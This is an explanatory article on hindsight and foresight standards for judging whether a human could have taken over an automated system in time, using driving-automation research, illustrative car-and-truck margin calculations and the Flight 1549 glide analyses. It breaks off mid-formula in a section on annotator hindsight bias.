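# Hindsight and Foresight Standards for Human Takeover of Automated Systems

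## What it means for a human to take over, and when

Hindsight and foresight standards are two ways of judging whether a person could have taken control of an automated system in time to prevent harm. Automation now does much of the steering of cars, flying of aircraft and running of industrial plants, and software agents carry out whole tasks on computers. In many of these settings, a human still has the job of stepping in when the automation goes wrong. If harm follows anyway, investigators, courts and the public want to know whether that person could have stopped it.

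Whether and when a human could have taken over depends on the standard used to judge it. Under the hindsight standard, people use facts that came to light after the event, including the outcome. Under the foresight standard, they consider only what a human in that position could reasonably have known and expected at the time. For a car at motorway speed, the two standards can differ by fifteen seconds on when the driver first had a chance to take over.

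Under either standard, a takeover is any act by which a human assumes control of an automated system, overrides it or stops it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a car that parks itself. The driver can pause the car while a group of small children passes. If the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree, the driver can park by hand or change a setting so that the car turns back sooner. Some systems have only a stop button. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, call the human's role in these systems "trivial monitoring" because the person can halt the machine but cannot otherwise affect what it computes, though they still consider this a crucial safety role.

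### The people who take over

What a human can notice depends a good deal on the job the design leaves them. Engineers have defined these jobs in most detail for cars. SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts automation into levels by the roles of the user, the automation and the rest of the vehicle.

At Levels 1 and 2, the car may steer and brake for long stretches, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals, and "must constantly supervise", according to a chart in SAE's magazine, *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* (2021). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a car industry guide, adds that a Level 2 driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning".

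At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task while it is on, and the driver becomes a "fallback-ready user", a term from Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's copy of the SAE table. This person may watch a film, as long as they resume driving when the system signals them to.

CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) distinguishes two roles for a remote monitor. Remote assistance means telling a stuck vehicle where to go without driving it, while remote driving means taking over the whole driving task from a distance. A remote assistant who has no means of driving or stopping the vehicle cannot take over, however early they see trouble.

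Outside driving, the usual terms are less precise. Chiodo and colleagues describe a human "in the loop" as someone who takes an active part in the system's work, and a human "on the loop" as someone who watches and steps in only when necessary. A supervising driver is "on the loop". The person's role also affects their legal duties, though the law does not always follow the engineers' levels of automation.

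### Requests and silent failures

A takeover request is a signal from the system that the human must take control. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) describe the usual sequence for a Level 3 car. The automation drives until it meets a situation beyond the conditions it was designed for. It then issues the request and may begin to slow down, while the driver stops any other activity, such as watching a film, and resumes control. The timing of the request determines how long the driver has to take over.

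All of this assumes that the system can detect its own trouble. In a silent failure, the system gives no warning, so the human has to detect the failure unaided. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues explain that this can happen when the system malfunctions, reaches a limit it has no record of, or misclassifies something in the road. They cite a 2016 Tesla crash in which the automation failed to identify a truck. A supervisor is at least required to be watching, but the design lets a fallback user read and gives them no reason to look up without an alert.

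In *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2019), 49 people followed a van in a driving simulator, with adaptive cruise control holding 100 km/h and a gap of 2.5 seconds. The van braked six times, and on the third and sixth occasions the cruise control did not respond and gave no alarm. Asked at the end what had first alerted them, 27 drivers said that the car had not braked as they expected, 12 said that the gap had closed more than it should have, 9 had noticed no failure, and one named a fault the researchers had not staged. These are recollections from people with about half an hour's practice on the system. Still, more than half of them were first alerted by the absence of expected braking, which a driver cannot notice until the car should have braked.

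### From noticing to acting

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) guidance on human reliability, a control-room crew has to perceive the relevant information, understand the situation, make the right decision and act in time to prevent the consequence. These steps carry over well to driving. A driver has to notice that the gap is closing, understand that the car is not going to deal with it, choose between braking and steering, and then act.

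Noticing and understanding take longer with automation than without it, and Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tried to model why. As a driver closes on an object, its image on the retina grows. Researchers call this looming, and the rate of growth divided by the size of the image gives roughly the inverse of the time left before collision. In the model, evidence for braking, A, builds up over time:

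dA/dt = k · ε(t) − m + noise

Here ε is the difference between the looming the driver sees and the looming the driver predicted, k is the weight given to this surprise, and m is all other evidence for and against braking. The driver brakes when A reaches 1. A driver without automatic braking predicts no looming, so all of it counts as surprise. A driver whose cruise control normally brakes predicts the looming seen from a car that slows in time, so only looming beyond that counts as surprise, and the surprise builds more slowly.

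A rival version leaves the prediction at zero and lowers k, assuming that watching a machine makes people less alert. After fitting, both versions matched the average delay in the simulator. The low-alertness version fitted the data somewhat better overall, but it predicted that the delay would shrink markedly when the van braked harder, and the experiment did not confirm this. It is still unclear whether drivers are slow because they trust the car to brake or because they are less alert, but in either case the delay builds up before the foot moves.

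The last step has its own delay. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models it as a queue, in which each command the driver chooses reaches the pedals after a fixed interval. The paper also points out that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, which carmakers commonly check, is only weakly related to whether the takeover goes safely.

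Liang and colleagues found two conventions for deciding when a takeover has begun. Some experimenters use the moment the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, typically a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input, partly because the time people take to position their hands varies little between scenarios and the movement may be largely reflex.

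### The time terms

Five terms turn the two standards into points on a clock.

- The latest effective moment is the last time at which an intervention would still have prevented the harm.
- The first warning is the first evidence available to the human that the situation will not go as expected.
- Available time runs from the first warning to the latest effective moment.
- Response time runs from the first warning to the start of the human's corrective action.
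- The margin is available time minus response time. When it is negative, the human could not have acted in time.

The NRC uses nearly the same scheme in a draft of its guidance. Its analysts begin with a "system time window", which runs from the start of the event until action no longer helps. They then subtract the delay before any cue reaches the operators to get the time available. If no cue ever comes, they assume that "the operators will not respond." A judge who relies on hindsight can credit the human with the whole window, since the fault is now common knowledge, while a judge who relies on foresight must subtract the delay. Both use the same latest effective moment, which depends on speed, distance and brakes, not on anyone's state of mind.

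A margin can also be calculated before or after a takeover, and Liang and colleagues warn against confusing the two. After a takeover, a researcher can subtract the driver's actual time from the time the system allowed. A designer uses the same arithmetic but has to predict the driver's time in advance and add a buffer, and measured response times range from under a second to nearly twenty seconds.

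### A car and a stationary truck

In a hypothetical case with illustrative figures, a supervised car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary truck. Twenty seconds before impact, a software fault develops that prevents the car from braking for the truck. No alarm sounds. The driver can brake but not swerve.

A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 30 m/s, full braking at 7.5 m/s² therefore takes 60 m, which the car would cover in 2.0 seconds without braking. The latest effective moment is therefore 2.0 seconds before the car would hit the obstacle at that speed.

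When the first warning comes depends on how the car normally brakes. Suppose it brakes for obstacles at a gentle 3 m/s², so that it would normally start braking 150 m from the truck, 5.0 seconds before impact. Until that point, the driver cannot see any difference between a car that is about to brake and one that is about to fail. When the car does not brake, the driver has a first warning and 3.0 seconds of available time. If the driver needs 2.0 seconds to conclude that the system has failed and 0.75 seconds to apply the brakes, the response time is 2.75 seconds. The margin is then 0.25 seconds, and the car stops 7.5 m short of the truck.

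Now suppose that the car normally brakes a little later and harder, at 4 m/s². The same driver responds just as quickly.

| | Car that normally brakes at 3 m/s² | Car that normally brakes at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 150 m, 5.0 s before impact | 112.5 m, 3.75 s before impact |
| Latest effective moment | 2.0 s before impact | 2.0 s before impact |
| Available time | 3.0 s | 1.75 s |
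| Response time | 2.75 s | 2.75 s |
| Margin | 0.25 s | −1.0 s |
| Result | stops 7.5 m short | hits the truck at about 21 m/s |
| From the fault to the latest effective moment | 18 s | 18 s |

The second driver crashed and the first did not, though the second did nothing worse. Both responded in 2.75 seconds, their brakes were equally strong, and the fault struck at the same instant. Mole and colleagues point out that reaction time is a poor guide to safety unless one also knows how long the vehicle had before it crossed a boundary. With these brakes and this driver, the margin turns negative once the car's normal braking is harder than about 3.2 m/s².

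An observer who knew of the fault when it arose had 18 seconds in both cases. That observer would need complete information about the car's present state, including its software, but no knowledge of the future beyond the assumption that the truck stays where it is. The driver could also physically have pressed the brake at any point in those 18 seconds, but a supervisor who always brakes before the car has had a chance to is driving by hand.

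Even the first car's margin is thin. The NRC draft expresses the margin as a percentage of the time required. Under the draft, analysts need a margin of 100%, or twice the time the average crew needs, before they can assume without further argument that there is enough time. The driver's margin of a quarter of a second is 9%. A 100% margin would require 5.5 seconds of available time, so the car would normally have to start braking 225 m from the truck, at 2 m/s². The NRC wrote its rule for trained crews following written procedures, so it isn't a test for cars, but it indicates how much slack planners want when lives depend on a human response. Analysts at a US national laboratory, PNNL (2024), add that single values for time required can hide the risk from differences between crews and conditions. In the car example, a driver who took half a second longer would hit the truck at about 11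 m/s.

Chiodo and colleagues classify insufficient reaction time and delayed notification as failures of process and workflow, separate from human failings such as fatigue or too much trust in the machine. By that classification, the second car's minus 1.0 seconds is a failure of process and workflow rather than of the driver.

The first warning can come earlier, though, if the driver has reason to expect trouble. In the simulator, drivers braked sooner at the second cruise control failure than at the first, which Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues interpret as a sign that the drivers no longer relied on the system. Under the foresight standard, a driver who had seen the same car fail to respond to a parked truck the week before would have grounds to brake well before the 5.0-second mark, because the standard includes what the driver already knew.

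## What an observer with full information can know

The hindsight standard lets a judge use facts that the human did not have, but it does not specify how many. An idealised observer, an imagined judge with complete information, might know what will happen, or only the current situation, or only what people and instruments had already detected. These observers can disagree about when a human should have taken over, so the claim that someone could have acted sooner means little unless the speaker specifies which observer they mean.

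### Three kinds of observer

The future-knowing observer knows the actual course of events, including chance events that have not happened yet. By this observer's standard, nearly every accident was avoidable, because the human could have switched the machine off beforehand.

The present-state observer knows the complete state of the world at each moment, including hidden faults, but can only estimate the odds of future events that are still uncertain, such as a gust of wind or another driver's choice. The observer who had 18 seconds in the car-and-truck example was a present-state observer. In a world without chance, an observer with enough computing power could work out the future from the present, but in practice nobody can work out what a pedestrian will do next.

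The pooled-evidence observer knows whatever any person, sensor or log had registered by that moment, including logs the operator never saw, and can combine it all at once. This observer would miss a crack that no sensor measures, which the present-state observer would see. An organisation could partly build a pooled-evidence observer, because the evidence already exists and only has to reach the operator.

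### Three different moments on one flight

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board, hit a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. It lost almost all thrust in both engines, and the crew landed it on the Hudson River. Everyone survived, five of them with serious injuries. This was not a takeover, because the crew were not overriding an automated system, but it is still a good test case because investigators examined both what the aircraft could physically have done and how long a real crew would have needed to decide to do it.

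The tower cleared the flight for takeoff at 15:24:54, and the plane hit the geese at 15:27:11, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). An observer who knew the future would have acted before the clearance, because holding the plane on the runway for a minute would probably have let the geese pass.

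A present-state observer would have known the height, speed and direction of every goose, and would have seen a collision becoming likely some seconds ahead. How many seconds depends on how steadily geese hold their course. Even once a collision was certain, it might not have led to disaster. The NTSB reports that from 1990 to 2008, bird strikes damaged a single engine on 3,239 turbine-powered civil aircraft in the United States and two engines on only 108. On Flight 1549, each engine took in at least two geese and lost thrust because one of them entered the core.

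The pooled-evidence observer would have had much less evidence before the strike. Radar recorded the birds, and the aircraft's path crossed a string of unidentified echoes ten seconds before the impact. But the radar picked up 14,614 echoes from objects without a transponder in about twenty minutes, without their altitude, and these could have come from birds, boats or rain. The pooled evidence did not justify a turn until the engines slowed.

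| Observer | What they know | First reason to change the flight's course |
|---|---|---|
| Future-knowing | The aircraft and the geese will meet at 15:27:11 | Before the takeoff clearance at 15:24:54 |
| Present-state | The position, height and speed of every goose | Some seconds before 15:27:11 |
| Pooled-evidence | Radar echoes without height, then engine speeds | About 15:27:13, as both engines slow down |

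The captain said "birds" one second before the impact and recognised within about four seconds of it that both engines were failing, so the crew knew of the failure almost as soon as the pooled evidence could show it. A present-state observer would also have known at once that the cores were wrecked and that thrust would never return. The flight data showed that combustion had not stopped, so relighting the engines could not help, though the engines' own sensors could detect only that something was wrong, not what kind of damage had occurred. The crew knew none of this, and the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines.

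### Calculating the latest effective moment

The latest effective moment does not depend on who is judging, but someone still has to calculate it. Roboticists have an exact definition to start from. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, define an inevitable collision state as one from which a robot will eventually hit something, whatever trajectory it follows. In symbols, a state s is an inevitable collision state if

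for every control sequence u, there is a time t ≥ 0 at which x(t; s, u) lies inside an obstacle,

where x(t; s, u) is the robot's position at time t if it starts from s and follows u. The latest effective moment is the last instant before the machine enters such a state.

A textbook section, *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall. At low speeds the region is hardly bigger than the obstacles, but it grows quickly with speed. A car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs half a metre to stop from 10 km/h and 51 metres to stop from 100 km/h.

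Because the definition says "for every", a single escape route is enough to keep a state out of the set, however complicated the route is and whether or not a human could find it or carry it out. The definition therefore gives the latest moment when a takeover could still work for a perfect operator with no reaction time.

The set of states from which a collision is inevitable is difficult to find, because a program that tries a finite list of manoeuvres can miss the one that works. *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by using reachable sets, which contain every state the robot could get to under any permitted control. Its example algorithm assumes that everything except the robot stays still.

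Althoff, Brand and colleagues (2011) point out in *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles* that the calculation must also consider obstacles together, not one at a time. A car might be able to swerve around a stalled lorry or a parked van, but not around both if they stand side by side. An investigator who leaves the van out of a reconstruction will wrongly conclude that the car could have avoided a collision.

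Most approximations of the set of inevitable collision states are either too conservative or fail to guarantee safety, according to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*. A conservative approximation counts some escapable states as inevitable collisions. This suits a designer, because the robot will keep further from danger than it needs to. In an accident inquiry, however, it makes the last moment for an effective takeover seem earlier than it was, which might clear an operator who still had time to act.

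An analysis involving moving obstacles also needs their future motion. A designer has to predict it, while an investigator can use the other car's recorded track and so has the same knowledge as an observer who could see the future. But that track only shows what the other driver did when nobody intervened. If the human had braked, the other driver might have braked too, or swerved, so even an observer who knows the actual future needs a model to work out what would have happened.

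One cautious solution is to allow for every movement that the others might make. In a crowd, however, so many states then count as possible inevitable collision states that the robot keeps stopping to wait. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* (Althoff, Althoff and colleagues) instead estimates a probability of collision for each state and models the obstacles as reacting to the robot. This approach gives no sharp last moment for escape. The chance of escape falls as time passes, and someone has to choose the threshold below which it is too low.

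Car engineers use a simpler family of measures, which *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) reviews. The starting point is the time to collision (TTC), the time left before two road users meet. For a manoeuvre m, such as braking, steering or full acceleration, the time to manoeuvre is

TTM(m) = the longest delay between 0 and TTC after which m still avoids the collision,

or minus infinity if m can no longer avoid it. The time to react is the largest of these values over a chosen list of manoeuvres:

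TTR = max TTM(m), for all m on the list.

In the car-and-truck example, the time to brake is 3.0 seconds when the car is 5.0 seconds from impact. If the driver could also clear the truck by swerving 2.5 m sideways at 5 m/s², the swerve would take 1.0 second, so the time to steer would be 4.0 seconds. By adding steering to the list of maneuvers, the engineer increases the time to react, and so the latest effective moment, from 3.0 to 4.0 seconds.

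The time to react can put the last moment too early, because the short list may leave out a manoeuvre that would have worked. It can also put it too late, because the formula covers only two road users and a third may be in the way of the swerve. The formula also treats the other road user's path as fixed, whatever the first one does. That is reasonable for a parked truck but doubtful for a cyclist, who may swerve to the same side as the car.

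### When LaGuardia went out of reach

For Flight 1549 the escape route was a runway, and the question was how far the aircraft could glide. The airport lay behind it, so it had to turn first, and turning uses up height. Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017), in *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, model this with a single formula:

g(θ) = g₀ cos θ

Here g₀ is the glide ratio in straight flight, the distance covered for each unit of height lost, and θ is the bank angle. With a g₀ of 17.25, an A320 banked at 30° glides at 14.92 to 1 and turns in a circle with a radius of 7,766 feet. It loses about 1,640 feet in half a turn. At 45° the glide ratio is worse, but the circle is so much tighter that the aircraft loses only about 1,160 feet in half a turn. The aircraft never got higher than about 3,060 feet.

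With that glide ratio, Paul and colleagues could generate a path to a runway up to 28 seconds after the strike, or up to 36 seconds with a ratio of 19 to 1. Because a little remaining thrust lengthens the glide, they propose calculating the actual ratio from the aircraft's sensor data during the emergency.

Atkins (2010), in *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, fed the recorded flight data into emergency planning software written years before the accident. The software searched for a landing path at four-second intervals after peak altitude. At 4 seconds it found a path to runway 31, which faced into the wind. At 8 seconds runway 31 was out of reach, but runway 13 was still reachable. At 12 seconds only runway 22 was reachable, with a crosswind and little margin, and at 16 seconds the software found no path to any runway.

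The paper's abstract gives the limit as about sixteen seconds after the bird strike. But by the NTSB's timeline, the aircraft reached its peak altitude about 19 seconds after the strike, so the last path that Atkins found began about 31 seconds after it. That time falls between the two figures from Paul and colleagues, although Atkins assumed no thrust and a poorer glide ratio, about 15 to 1, at a lower speed that allowed tighter turns. The three results differ by at most eight seconds, on a flight that lasted only three and a half minutes after the strike.

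The NTSB put pilots in an Airbus engineering simulator and had them try to reach a runway from a point just before the loss of thrust. It made 20 runs and threw out five because of poor data or simulator faults.

| Runway, with an immediate turn | Runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19, in New Jersey | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

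These pilots had been fully briefed on what was coming. In one run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back towards runway 13, to allow time for recognising how much thrust was lost and deciding what to do, and the attempt failed. A single run is weak evidence, but it agrees with Atkins, whose software found no path at about the same point.

If the strike is the first warning and the 35 seconds are the response time, the margin is −7 seconds with the lower glide ratio from Paul and colleagues and +1 second with the higher one. The 35-second allowance seems fair, and perhaps too short, because 35 seconds after the real strike the captain was still reading a heading back to the controller. He told the controller 25 seconds later that he could not make runway 13.

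### A possible action may not be a justified one

The latest effective moment depends on physics. The first moment at which action is justified depends on the evidence, and on what it would cost to act if the evidence turned out to be misleading. A simple rule puts the two together: intervene when

p × L > C,

where p is the probability of a harm that the intervention would prevent, L is the size of that harm, and C is the cost of intervening. If a crash costs 100 units and a stop costs 1, any risk above 1% is enough to justify stopping. If the intervention itself costs 50, the risk has to exceed 50%. The latest effective moment can be the same in both cases, yet the second operator needs far stronger evidence and will usually have to wait longer for it.

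In testimony that Atkins quotes, Captain Chesley Sullenberger called a turn towards LaGuardia "an irrevocable choice, eliminating all other options", and said that he had to be sure of reaching the airport before he chose it. A person in doubt can ordinarily wait for better evidence as long as the last moment for effective intervention is still some way off, but on this flight every few seconds of waiting put another runway out of reach.

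Better information might not have changed the decision either. Suppose a missed runway means a crash in a built-up area. A return then makes sense only if its chance of success is higher than the chance that everyone survives a landing on the water. In the simulator, an immediate turn to runway 13 worked in five of seven runs, or 71%, and immediate turns to all runways worked in 53%. Nobody can give a comparable figure for landing on the river. The NTSB concluded that ditching offered the highest probability of survival, but it also attributed the good result largely to luck: clear weather, calm water, a very experienced crew, rafts the flight was not required to carry, and ferries close by.

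A present-state observer who knew that the engines would not recover might therefore have chosen the river while LaGuardia was still within reach. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) quotes a filing in which Airbus took a similar view. Airbus considered a return to runway 13 technically feasible but still thought the Hudson was the most appropriate decision. On that view, turning back was never the right choice, even while it was still possible.

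### What full information is good for

Full information is most useful for finding causes and improving designs. Investigators can compare what a present-state observer would have known with what the crew knew, and each piece of missing information is something a sensor or display might supply. For example, the crew tried to relight the engines without knowing that the attempts were useless. The NTSB considered it unreasonable to expect pilots to diagnose complex engine damage in an emergency, and recommended that regulators help complete a system that would show pilots whether an engine could still work. The US Navy and NASA had both started developing such technology, but their projects had ended for lack of money.

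The same comparison showed faults in the crew's checklist, which Airbus had written for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet. The crew got through about a third of its three pages and didn't reach the part on ditching. The NTSB asked for a separate low-altitude checklist and matching training. The airline's pilots had practised the failure at 25,000 feet, and at least one engine restarted in every exercise.

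Atkins proposes giving the crew the planning software's calculation. The software needs less than a second to find a runway and a path to it, and could show the result to the pilot and air traffic control. During the real emergency, the controller had no data on how far the aircraft could glide, so after the captain refused the runway 13 approach, the controller suggested runways 31 and 4, which required longer routes.

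Pooled evidence is not necessarily an easier source of improvements, even though it requires no new sensor. The departure controller had set his screen to leave out radar echoes that did not move like aircraft. The NTSB judged this appropriate because showing every echo would have made it impossible to control traffic effectively. Someone who reviews the recording afterward knows which of the 14,614 echoes to look at, but putting them all on the controller's screen would have made it harder for him to use the evidence they contained.

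Critics object that a route was never open to the crew if no one in the cockpit could have recognised it in time, even if an observer with full information can identify it. CBS News, reporting on the simulator results, pointed out that a successful return required an immediate decision with almost no time to assess the situation, and that the captain had no way of knowing it would work.

The objection is right about the crew, but the calculation still has a purpose. Whether a glide path to runway 13 existed depends on the aircraft, the wind and the distance, not on what anyone knew. Whether the captain should have taken it is a question of responsibility. The NTSB treated these questions separately. It reported the eight successful landings, stated that an immediate turn left out the time a crew needs to recognise the emergency and decide what to do, and supported the captain's choice.

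The calculation is also more conclusive when it shows that the harm was unavoidable. If even a present-state observer could not have prevented it, then greater alertness, more training or better displays would not have helped the operator, and the remedy has to come earlier. If the harm was avoidable, investigators still have to ask whether a human could have seen how to avoid it in time. The NTSB found no remedy for the birds themselves. Engines of this type have to pass a test with a 2.5-pound bird in the core, but the geese weighed about eight pounds. Industry and regulators told investigators that an engine able to survive a bird that size would be impractical to build.

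## What a human supervisor could anticipate at the time

The foresight standard measures a supervisor against what a human in that position could have anticipated, but "a human" could mean at least four different people. In the same emergency, one of them may be able to respond with seconds to spare while another could not respond in time.

### Four people to measure by

One standard is what the actual person there could anticipate, however tired or distracted they were. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that an Uber vehicle driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the backup driver was watching television on her phone. By this standard, she had very little warning because she wasn't looking at the road. Used alone, the standard would excuse anyone who stopped paying attention.

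A typical supervisor responds as most people in that job do, lapses included. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites evidence that drivers' gaze wanders more under hands-off Level 2 automation and that they glance less often at the places that matter for safety. One user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said of their early drives, "I was just not paying attention." If a typical supervisor would also have missed the hazard, that is a reason to doubt the design of the job, but it doesn't show that this supervisor did the job properly.

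The careful person knows the system's published limits, keeps watching, and acts on early signs of trouble, as the job requires. Experiments can show how many people meet this standard, but averaging participants' response times doesn't give the careful person's response time, because the standard describes what a supervisor should do.

The idea of a human who is never distracted comes from engineering. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an unimpaired road user whose eyes are on the conflict. The researchers work at Waymo, which builds self-driving cars, and want a human benchmark for such cars. Their road user has ordinary expectations, and the model leaves out the precautions a careful driver takes, such as moving a foot to the brake before anything has gone wrong.

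Suppose the car from the earlier example, which normally brakes for obstacles at 3 m/s², again heads for a stationary truck at 30 m/s and fails silently. The truck's hazard lights are flashing, so anyone who looks can tell that it is not moving. The latest effective moment is 2.0 seconds before impact for everyone. The other figures are illustrative.

| Yardstick | What this person is doing | First warning, before impact | Response time | Margin |
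|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual person | Reading a phone, looks up late | 3.0 s | 2.0 s | −1.0 s |
| Typical person | Glancing away as the car should start to brake | 4.5 s | 2.75 s | −0.25 s |
| Never distracted | Watching the truck, expecting the car to brake | 5.0 s | 2.75 s | 0.25 s |
| Careful person | Knows that the system can miss stationary vehicles | 6.0 s | 1.25 s | 2.75 s |

When the first warning occurred depends on the standard used, because the standard determines which evidence counts as available. A standard based on a human who is never distracted counts anything visible through the windscreen, while one based on the actual person counts only what they were looking at. A careful driver who knows the system's limits treats the truck itself as a warning and takes over before the car misses its braking point. This driver will also take over many times when the car would have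 stopped by itself.

Response time also varies with both the person and the urgency of the situation. The driver with the phone responds faster than the typical driver because the truck is already close when they look up.

### Why a fixed reaction time fails

In an influential 2000 paper, which Engström and colleagues discuss, Marc Green proposed reaction times of about 0.7 seconds for events the driver expects, 1.25 seconds for unexpected but common signals such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for surprises, such as something suddenly entering the road. It would be convenient to subtract one of these values from the available time.

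Green's values account for what the driver expects but not for how fast the situation develops. A meta-analysis cited by Engström and colleagues compared experiments in which the vehicle ahead brakes. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and differences in the scenarios explained 88% of the variance between studies. The most important difference was the time gap between the two vehicles when the one in front began to brake, with drivers taking longer to respond when the gap was longer.

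Engström and colleagues also collected four simulator studies with a wider spread. In the table, ramp-up time is their measure of how slowly evidence of danger builds up, and the predictions come from the model described below.

| Gap when the lead vehicle braked | Lead vehicle's braking | Ramp-up time | Observed average response | Model's prediction | Green's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 0.60 g | 0.7 s | 1.04 s | 0.94 s | 1.25 s |
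| 1.5 s | 0.51 g | 2.6 s | 2.18 s | 1.87 s | 1.25 s |
| 1.5 s (trucks) | 0.35 g | 2.9 s | 1.82 s | 2.02 s | 1.25 s |
| 2.5 s | 0.55 g | 3.6 s | 3.16 s | 2.36 s | 1.25 s |

Green's fixed figure of 1.25 seconds is roughly right for the fastest emergency but almost two seconds too short for the slowest. Someone who applied it to the drivers in the last row would call them badly inattentive, though they were an ordinary group responding to a slower emergency. Green has since pointed out this limitation.

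The same pattern holds when automation fails. Mole and colleagues had drivers supervise automated steering around a bend in a simulator. The steering drifted off course without warning, at a rate that varied from trial to trial, and drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. For each extra second before the car would have left the road, they took about 0.64 seconds longer to react, so they gained only about 0.36 seconds to correct the steering. On the fitted line, drivers with 3 seconds available reacted after about 1.6 seconds, and drivers with 6 seconds reacted after about 3.5.

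A fixed reaction time also has to be measured from some starting moment. In a laboratory, the experimenter tells people to press a pedal when they see a light, and measures from when the light turns on. On a road there may be no such moment. Engström and colleagues borrow an example from Fajen and Devaney, in which a driver approaches a tollbooth. The driver can see the booth from far away but has no reason to brake yet, so it makes no sense to measure their braking from then. In another example, a car on a side road approaches a junction at a steady speed and fails to give way. The driver on the main road has had it in view all along, and nothing about the car changes when it becomes dangerous.

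### Starting the clock at the first surprise

Engström and colleagues start from what the driver believes. They build on models like the one Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues used for cruise control failures, in which surprise at looming accumulates until the driver brakes. They extend surprise to anything that contradicts a prior belief. A driver following another car might think it very likely that the car will carry on. If it brakes instead, the surprise shifts the driver's belief towards "it is braking", and the driver acts once that belief is strong enough. Lowering the threshold for acting reduces late responses but causes more false alarms.

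Whether a brake light serves as a warning can therefore depend on where it appears. It is surprising on an open motorway, but a driver approaching a red traffic light expects it and may already be slowing down. Prior beliefs also depend on experience. Engström and colleagues note that French and American drivers might respond differently to the same conflict, so what counts as a typical driver depends on the place.

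To apply the idea to recorded driving, annotators watch a video and mark two times. T1 is when the driver could first see evidence that contradicts the prior belief. T2 is when the driver should have no doubt left. For a car closing on another from behind, annotators put T2 where the image of the vehicle ahead is widening at 0.05 radians per second, a value that Engström and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. The ramp-up time is T2 − T1. The response time runs from T1 to the start of the evasive manoeuvre, including foot movement and any delay in the brakes.

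The data came from SHRP2, a US project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. From its rear-end crashes and near-crashes, the researchers examined 60 and kept 36 in which the driver was unimpaired and had their eyes on the road. A straight line through these gave

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time (in seconds).

If the evidence arrives all at once, the model gives 0.63 seconds. If it builds up over two seconds, the model gives 1.57.

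Ramp-up time and response time were moderately correlated (0.55), so ramp-up time accounts for about 30% of the variation in response time between individual events. The fitted line explains 62% of the variance in average response times across the four simulator studies, but four points are few, and three of them lie beyond the longest ramp-up time in the fitted data. The researchers also excluded five events in which the driver did not respond at all. That is reasonable when measuring response times, but it means the result can't be used to estimate how likely a person is to respond.

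The method can be applied to the truck with its hazard lights off. The driver is now steering and braking by hand and assumes that the truck is moving. The image of an object of width W at distance d, approached at speed v, widens at about Wv/d². Engström and colleagues treat widening slower than 0.005 radians per second as invisible. For a truck 2.5 m wide and a car at 30 m/s, the widening becomes visible at 122 m, 4.1 seconds before impact, and reaches 0.05 radians per second at 39 m, 1.3 seconds before impact. For this ramp-up time of 2.8 seconds, the model predicts a response time of 1.9 seconds, so the driver brakes with a margin of about 0.1 seconds. With Green's response time of 1.25 seconds, the margin would have been 0.8 seconds. The model missed one of the simulator averages by 0.8 seconds, so its error can match or exceed either margin.

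A supervisor's prior belief must include the automation: the driver believes that the truck is moving and that the car will brake if it has to. If the car normally brakes at 3 m/s², it should start braking 150 m from the truck. At that distance, a driver without other cues can't yet see that the gap is closing, so the lack of braking doesn't surprise them. The first warning comes 4.1 seconds before impact instead of 5.0. If this driver also needs 2.75 seconds to respond, the margin falls from 0.25 seconds to about −0.7 seconds, and the car hits the truck at about 17 m/s.

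### Can annotators ignore what they know?

Annotators know that every clip they watch ends in a crash or near-crash. This is a problem for a method meant to capture foresight, because someone who knows the car ahead is about to stop may see an early flicker of its brake lights as a warning.

Engström and colleagues use written rules to limit the effect of hindsight. A brake light does not count as surprising if the driver could see a queue or a junction ahead, if the road runs downhill, or if the light had already gone on and off in the previous few seconds. Braking where a driver would expect it counts as surprising only if it is harder than about 3 m/s². These rules help because they refer to what was visible at the time. Two annotators work on each clip and discuss any difference of 300 milliseconds or more. But both know how the clip ends, so their judgments could be consistent and still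 be influenced by hindsight. The researchers accept that some subjectivity remains.

How much an error in T1 matters depends on the yardstick. Let L be the latest effective moment and E the moment when the driver acted. The actual driver's margin is

(L − T1) − (E − T1) = L − E,

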